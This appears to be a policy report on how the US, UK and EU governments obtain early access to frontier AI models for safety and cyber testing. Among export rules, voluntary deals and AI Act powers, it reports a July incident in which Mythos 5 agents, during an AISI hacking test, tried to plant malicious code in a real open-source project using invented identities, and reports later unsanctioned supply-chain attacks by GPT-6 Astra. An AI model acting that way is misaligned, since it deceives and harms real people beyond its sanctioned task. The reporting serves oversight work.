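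The regulation is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress in June would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

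Commerce's best reply is probably that access lets foreigners copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can similarly reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make a program controlled, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model controlled.

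These objections help safety bodies that only want to query a model, but not those that want its weights, because handing over weights probably does count as releasing technology. That makes access to weights, the deepest form of access, the easiest for the US government to block lawfully.

No court had settled any of this when the directive ended. Legion LegalTech, a start-up with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The 2018 act also makes future challenges harder, because it exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

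Politicians had little more influence. Members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the directive seemed to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). European leaders met both Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the directive with them, according to RUSI.

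A legally doubtful order can still work, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a court rules.

### The case for American review first

The administration has given, or implied, three reasons for controlling who sees a model and when.

Early access to a model that finds software flaws gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The executive order directs agencies to help US federal offices, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models for defence. This is a good reason to delay general release, but a weaker reason to make allied defenders wait, since their hospitals and banks face the same attackers.

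Allies get some benefit from an American head start. If a US bank finds a flaw in Windows or Linux, the patch protects users everywhere. But the patch does nothing for software that only a German ministry uses, or for a network that a Japanese utility has set up badly. Those organisations have to find such problems themselves. Axios reported that losing the two models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. How much harm this did in June is unclear, because the shutdown was short and older models remained available. A European Commission spokesman said the shutdown underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

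The argument hardly applies to safety bodies. Letting AISI look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards does not make an Ohio hospital easier to attack, unless someone steals the testers' login or the British government uses the model against American systems. Officials have to weigh those risks against the value of what the testers find.

In June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to protect frontier models from foreign theft and Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Having fewer users makes a restricted model easier to guard, but nationality is a crude way to choose them, and the government soon stopped relying on it. From 26 June, a British citizen working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while one working for AISI could not. If the government trusted the company's security,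 it could in principle have checked AISI's in the same way, but it published no standard for foreign organisations to meet.

According to Axios, the administration believed that a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards meant the model could be made to help hackers, and said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Only one case in the report showed how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

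Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests deserve some caution. But the government did not publish evidence against them, and CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, praised even the old safeguards. Officials could still reasonably have wanted a pause while they investigated a three-day-old model with millions of users. But the flaw can't explain a restriction based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same trick. The order affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

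Critics also object to the secrecy. Keeping the hacking threshold classified is defensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below it, and adversaries would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Those reasons don't justify hiding the rules on how a developer can contest a decision or who may see a covered model. A foreign government can't show that it qualifies for access if it hasn't seen the rules. RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the EU's AI Office, whose powers come from a published law.

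### The rules since autumn 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent American agreement of the autumn, does little to clarify matters for foreign testers because none of its four commitments concerns sharing models with other governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised better internal controls, staff with enough authority to oversee models, outside audits and a board committee to check progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

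On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last topic could plausibly include who may receive a model abroad, but the task force has not announced a rule on that.

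In early December it agreed dates for the accord's promises. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January. These pledges are still voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Even so, the auditors could weaken AISI's position, because a developer that can show customers an outside audit has less need of a British one.

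Sharing abroad therefore still depends on the arrangements from the summer. Developers that joined the August framework are expected to let the US government see a covered model first. Commerce has withdrawn its June directive but not given up the power it claimed, and could send another letter to any developer at short notice. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that Commerce instead publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that all developers would know in advance.

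In October, the White House reportedly dropped its objection to early British testing. No published US rule now forbids developers from letting AISI query an unreleased model, but none protects them if they do. A cautious company will probably ask US officials first, which gives them a chance to object before AISI gets access.

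## The United Kingdom: expertise without legal power

No law has ever entitled AISI to access a model. Its access began with promises that developers had made to a British prime minister, and deepened once AISI could offer them useful testing. The US government supported this arrangement at first, but interrupted it in September 2026.

### From promises to agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers and a group of governments agreed that states should have a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. The companies did not specify which models they would share, how early or in what form, so it would have been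 hard to show that any of them had broken the commitment.

AISI gained access to models slowly. It announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment, but in April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it test their models at that stage. Google DeepMind was the only leading lab that Politico's sources said had allowed anything close to this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that he liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but that it was very hard to put into practice.

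AISI became a more capable laboratory during 2024. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office in San Francisco, and had released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and some American evaluators now use Inspect.

The other was that AISI gained an American partner. In April 2024 the British and US institutes agreed to test models together and to share access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute that August. The two institutes then published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The breakthrough therefore can't be credited to British expertise alone, because the companies may have been responding to the US government as much as to AISI.

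Access became much deeper after that. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in configurations it did not sell, along with internal security information and data from its filters. OpenAI also provided non-public tools and details of its safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use, which no one could do with an ordinary customer account.

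That same month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). When an MP asked in January which companies besides Google DeepMind had shared their latest models before release, Narayan declined in a written answer to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. AISI publishes results only where it can, so the public record of its access is incomplete and outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

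### What the tests found and what developers changed

Much of AISI's published work on hacking uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, The Next Web reported. In May, a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

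These tests measured the model's ability and were not designed to find a flaw that Anthropic could fix. They were probably useful to the company because an outside laboratory had confirmed how capable the model was, which supported the decision not to sell it widely.

Tests of safeguards lead more directly to changes. In the work Ticong describes, government researchers looked for ways around Anthropic's protections while the company was still building them, and Anthropic changed them in response. Neither side has published enough detail to show how much safer the models became. But developers can use such findings immediately, which helps explain why companies kept sharing with a body that could not force them to.

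The most consequential test of 2026 went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with open access to the internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, though the tests had started three days earlier.

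AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented online identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

Ticong reports that Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It also analysed the model's behaviour itself, separately from the follow-up that AISI (2026) published in October. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's discovery may have contributed to that improvement, but Mythos 5.1 came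 out only four weeks after the incident report, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work already.

The incident could have raised or lowered AISI's standing with developers. The institute had found a dangerous behaviour that a more cautious test might have missed, but it had also let a developer's model attack strangers from a government network. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

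The newest results come from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

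The models had their cyber safeguards off, faced no defenders on the network, and had more initial access than AISI had intended because of a setup error. Even so, the result supports the "critical" rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models. It also helped the British government, because the NCSC could tell organisations to reassess their resilience on the basis of a British test (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

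### Google DeepMind's London base

Britain may have an advantage that few other countries share, because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. However, Google has owned DeepMind since 2014.

Google has the longest record of sharing of the three main developers. It was ahead of the others in sharing in 2024, gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 in 2025 and signed a new research agreement with the institute that December. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 that AISI also had access to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, which the company had not released because of safety concerns.

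DeepMind's London base may well have made the early cooperation easier. It also gave AISI a pool of people to hire from, and by early 2024 the institute was recruiting senior DeepMind staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are headquartered in San Francisco, were also giving AISI deep access by 2025, so a company doesn't need a British headquarters to cooperate in this way.

It also offers little protection against the US government. Google is an American company, so the Commerce Department can send it a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. A similar order could in principle stop Google from sharing a model with its own British researchers. That would disrupt Google's work far more than the June order disrupted Anthropic's, which might make US officials hesitate.

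It is unclear whether the September 2026 dispute affected Google. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House's request. But *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, included Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again in October.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after AISI had tested it.

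By 9 September, the Financial Times had reported the omission. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with the company and pointed to the Astra test. Privately, officials feared that American developers in general were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not link it to the July incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

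On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models between them, and President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to wait for US testing, and that the request had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, but also "because they're American companies". On 25 September, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model, according to Stan. Both companies declined to comment.

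**From 28 September to 1 October**, AISI continued to publish. In new simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The request concerned new models, so AISI could keep working on those it already had.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied privately. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and said that Britain had worked closely with the US government to secure it. He partly credited a recent AI summit involving King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last,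 he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Reports disagree on whether the White House made its request before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic's decision. Stan treats the missing model as a sign that the company had agreed to wait. Kelly, however, connects the request to the models released on 22 September, three weeks later. None of them gives a date for the request.

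The US official claimed that reviewing models first was existing policy, which would be consistent with an earlier, unannounced request. But a restriction on customers had not always applied to AISI. Ticong points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 while Anthropic was otherwise limiting it to US organisations. The July incident took place during that period, nearly four weeks after the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement. Something may have changed in Washington or at Anthropic between July and September.

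Public evidence shows that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and that the White House had made its request by 24 September and withdrawn it by 11 October. The evidence does not show that the request caused Anthropic to withhold the model.

The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is also approximate. It runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, and the request may have started earlier. AISI's access was incomplete for at least 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

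### Whether AISI had the November models early

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These were the two companies' first major launches after the reversal, so they were a good test of whether early access had really resumed.

No public evidence shows that AISI had any of these models before release. It published its GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. That was enough time to do the testing after release, since each of the model's attempts took about five hours, according to Constantin's headline. But OpenAI must have done more than sell AISI an account, because AISI tested a version without cyber safeguards, which customers could not buy.

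There is less evidence about Anthropic. METR, a private American evaluator, reported on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). By 1 December, AISI had published no Zero Energy results for an Anthropic model, although it expected to test other developers' models later. It may have tested Mythos 5.2 in another way and kept the results private, as government policy allows. OpenAI may therefore have resumed full cooperation while Anthropic did not, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that.

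### Expertise, diplomacy and permission

One interpretation of the autumn's events is that AISI's expertise and British diplomacy persuaded the White House to withdraw its request within weeks. AISI's expertise has been widely praised. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that most people he knew would name Britain as the leading country in testing AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", The Next Web reported.

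The White House's position changed between 24 September and 11 October, while AISI's expertise stayed the same. That expertise therefore can't explain why access stopped and then resumed, but it can explain why the companies wanted to share a model once Washington allowed it and why British ministers thought the access was worth pressing for.

Diplomacy is a more likely cause of the reversal, though most of the evidence comes from the Telegraph's report and from Narayan, who had an obvious interest in taking credit. US agencies may also have finished reviewing the September models by then, in which case they gave up little by lifting the request. The administration was becoming more interested in AI safety anyway. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. No one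 has published what Britain offered in return, if anything.

The other reading is that the episode proved access can be revoked. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, took this view in September, calling the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He said that a British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", and argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

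McBride's two-year forecast looks too confident, given how soon the White House changed its mind, but his reading fits the evidence better than the first. Britain regained permission to ask for models but has no right to receive them, and the minister who negotiated the outcome would not promise that it would last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of AISI, also conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

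The direct damage was probably small. AISI missed at least one important model and perhaps the three from 22 September, which were already on general sale when Politico's report appeared. It could test those as a customer, with their safeguards on, but it lost the chance to find weaknesses before launch. A longer interruption would do more harm, because its staff would have less reason to stay and developers would get used to working without it.

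### A legal duty to share models

Some critics think Britain should stop relying on companies' goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said in September that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not required them to submit models for testing. Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament in July 2026, although he accepted that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He argued that AISI already had the access it needed, which was harder to argue by September.

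His October speech did not announce a testing duty either. He urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. According to Butcher, the government was also preparing amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make companies running critical infrastructure report more AI-related breaches. Those changes concern organisations that AI might be used to attack, and would not give AISI access to models.

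A separate private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would outlaw work on superintelligent AI in Britain and have ministers track and limit systems that could lead to it, Jones reported. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support. It also focuses on development inside Britain, but American companies do most of their development elsewhere.

Parliament can impose duties on foreign companies, but it can enforce them only through something the company has or wants in Britain, such as staff, assets or customers. The Online Safety Act, for example, applies to foreign websites with British users and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan in 2025, the site refused to pay and challenged the regulator in a US court. OpenAI and Anthropic would find a British fine harder to ignore, because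 they have offices and paying customers in Britain.

The simplest testing law would forbid a company from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had examined it for a set period. If the law covered only products on sale there, it would have missed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was not offered in Britain. Its general-release twin, Fable 5.1, was on sale there, so a law that covered the underlying model, including versions with fewer safeguards, would have reached both. It still would not have covered a model that the developer kept for internal use.

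Parliament would also have to decide whether the duty applied to the model alone or to an agent that can use tools, passwords and the internet, as eWeek notes. The July incident suggests that testing the model alone would miss important risks, but testing agents requires far more time and better containment.

A British law requiring access to a model could not override a formal American order. If the Commerce Department prohibited the export, the developer could not obey both governments and would almost certainly obey the American one. Britain could then fine the company or block its products, but neither would give AISI access to the model.

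The law would be more useful against an informal request like the one in September. If British law had required the companies to share, they could have replied that they had no choice, which would have made sharing look less like defiance. They would also have faced a penalty for refusing to share.

In the invented example used earlier, a 5% chance of a $60 million American penalty turned a $2 million gain from sharing into a $1 million loss. An expected British fine of more than $1 million would make sharing worthwhile again. But American officials might resent the law and blame companies for complying with it. If that doubled the chance of the American penalty to 10%, its expected cost would rise to $6 million, and the expected fine would have to exceed $4 million.

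Resentment is a real risk. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who has represented 4chan against Ofcom, suggested in September that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. His comment shows how a disagreement over one British law can extend to another subject, though it does not show that the White House withheld models because of Britain's speech regulation.

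If testing became a legal duty, AISI could lose the most valuable access it has had, which would be difficult to write into a statute. A law can require a company to provide a working model two weeks before launch, but it is harder to require engineers to share half-finished safeguards, explain how their filters fail or answer questions promptly. A company under a legal duty may let its lawyers decide the minimum it must provide, and it would have more reason to worry that test results could lead to a fine.

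The strength of this objection depends on how reliable the goodwill is. The objection was strong in July, when all three main developers were sharing voluntarily. It is weaker now, because one request from the White House paused that sharing.

Parliament could limit the damage by creating a reserve power, which ministers would use only if a developer refused a reasonable voluntary agreement. It could also give enforcement to a body other than AISI and bar that body from fining companies over weaknesses AISI finds before release. Developers would then have less to fear from cooperating honestly. But the power would have to work quickly. A model may be only weeks from launch when its developer refuses, and the developer would lose very little by refusing if overturning the refusal took months.

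## The European Union: a legal right to demand access

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law, the AI Act, that lets officials order a developer to give them access to its model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce this part of the act through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but had announced no fines. No public report shows that it had ordered any company to let it test a model.

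### Which models the law covers

The Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a list of answers for businesses, the European Commission says it can also designate a model because of how autonomously it works or which tools it uses, and that it considers the Act's definitions broad enough to cover AI agents. The frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost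 certainly qualify. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A developer's duties don't depend on its nationality, so a company in San Francisco that sells access to customers in Lyon has the same duties as a French one. But the legal definition, which *Recital 97* explains, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Much of the argument about the law's reach comes from that exception.

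### From a question to a fine

If an American company sells a model in the EU, the AI Office might want to test a version with the safeguards switched off, and the company might not want to allow it.

The office would probably start with talks, since the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and says it will use its formal powers if those are not enough. The company does not risk a fine just for declining to talk.

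The next step is a written request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an official online copy of that part of the Act, the Commission can ask for documents the company must already keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but the Act doesn't specify the deadline's length. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If it doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company also risks a fine if it ignores that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

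The AI Office can demand access to the model itself under *Article 92*. It must consult the AI Board, a group of representatives from the member states, and can act only if the documents did not settle whether the company was complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU as a whole. An official panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a "qualified alert". According to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

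The Commission must specify in its decision the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July to settle the procedure, lists source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. AISI is not known to have had access this deep from any developer.

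The regulation also lets the Commission make the developer turn off logging of the Commission's testers where this is necessary to keep an evaluation confidential. This stops the developer from working out what the testers are looking for. It also removes a record that could reveal a stolen login, so a security team could reasonably object.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or any other, in at least the past 12 months. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it could count against the most experienced private evaluators, who learned the work by testing models for these companies.

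If the company needs more time, it can ask for an extension before the deadline passes. If it refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the Commission's file. After that, the Commission can fine the company for withholding access if it acted intentionally or negligently, as it clearly does when it openly refuses.

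The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, but the company can ask a judge to suspend it.

Only the reply period has a fixed minimum, which is 21 days. A very fast case might take two weeks for documents, two for access, four to write the findings, three for the reply and four for the final decision. That is 15 weeks in all, longer than the 12 weeks before Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1. Real cases are likely to be much slower. The Commission took almost two years to fine Elon Musk's social network X, its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act.

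A company can't avoid a fine by waiting, because the Commission has five years to impose one and each new request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. But a fine in 2029 would do little to help someone who wanted to know in 2026 whether a model was dangerous.

Article 93 gives the Commission two quicker options. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine the company if it doesn't comply. It can also ask for specific measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so a company that blocks the evaluation also prevents this second request.

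The July regulation adds interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. To use them, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A refusal to share would not be enough by itself. A company could also dispute whether the power is valid, because Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures and the regulation is only supposed to supply the procedure for using those articles.

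### How large the fine could be

*Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's turnover were €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure sets the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The cap on fines, 3% of the previous year's turnover, equals about 11 days of that year's sales. For a fast-growing company, it equals fewer days of current sales. If turnover was €10 billion last year and is €40 billion this year, a fine imposed this year can't exceed €300 million, which is less than three days of current sales. The actual fine could be far below the cap, since the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

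A maximum fine might cost a company at least as much as Anthropic lost during the 18 days of the American directive in June 2026. But the directive took effect within hours, while the fine would follow months of proceedings, and a court might reduce it on appeal.

A rich company could decide to pay the fine and keep refusing. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally charge a company for each day it continues to disobey, but sets no rate for them. The threat to withdraw a model is more serious, because the company could lose its European sales. Carrying out that threat would also have a downside for the Commission, because European businesses would lose a product they use.

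These penalties, like a British testing law, would not give regulators access to a model that the Commerce Department had forbidden the company to export. In that case, the Commission would have to decide whether a fine was proportionate.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model before launch. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched and found nobody suitable. They also promise to give independent evaluators free access after launch, including to the model's reasoning steps and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

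The code is of limited use to a government that wants access, because the company mostly chooses its own evaluators and can keep its promise without ever giving a model to the AI Office, let alone to AISI.

The code also leaves "sufficient" access undefined, and the July regulation only requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities could reasonably argue that appropriate access includes the weights. The developer could reasonably reply that it means supervised queries on the company's own machines, because leaked weights can't be recalled.

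Under the code, the company first decides what is "appropriate", and an evaluator who disagrees can only complain. When the Commission demands access under Article 92 of the Act, it makes that decision itself, and the company has to comply or contest the demand. The Commission still seems to be finding out how developers read the code. According to Euractiv, the questions it sent them in August included how much access they give outside evaluators.

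The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed all of it in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that it does. Signing may reduce a later fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account.

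### How ENISA got Mythos 5

While the Commission was preparing to use its new powers, the EU's best-known request for a model went through ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and relied on persuasion. ENISA wanted Anthropic's restricted models for defence. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the concern in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model can create an attack within minutes or hours for the price of some computing.

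In June ENISA lost its chance to join Project Glasswing, and Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, following "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA got it three months after the first selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

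The length of the negotiation is unclear. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months in its headline but dates the talks from June in its text. Both could be right if the EU first asked for Mythos Preview in April and started new talks when Mythos 5 replaced it, though neither side has published a timeline.

American export law explains only part of the delay. ENISA waited 93 days from the release of Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department's directive was in force for 18 of them. No published order blocked access during the other 75. OpenAI had given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of Astra's release, so the US government was not keeping every powerful model from the EU at that point. Anthropic's caution, its informal talks with US officials, or both probably account for most of the wait.

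BDM connects ENISA's access to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article puts duties on developers and gives nobody a right to access a model. Only the Commission and its AI Office hold the powers in Articles 91 to 93, so ENISA can't use them. The Commission sent its first formal requests 17 days before it announced ENISA's access, so Anthropic may have wanted to be on good terms with Brussels. No public evidence shows that the Commission used or threatened to use the Act to get Mythos 5.

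Because Europeans could buy Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, the AI Office had a plausible claim from August to evaluate the underlying model, including a version with fewer safeguards. But this access would have been for an investigation, and would not have let ENISA use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in a Greek power company's software, which is the kind of use a defender cares about.

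### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which he considers misleading.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name. The questions covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor a model's use after release, and protection against theft, including theft by an AI. Her office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

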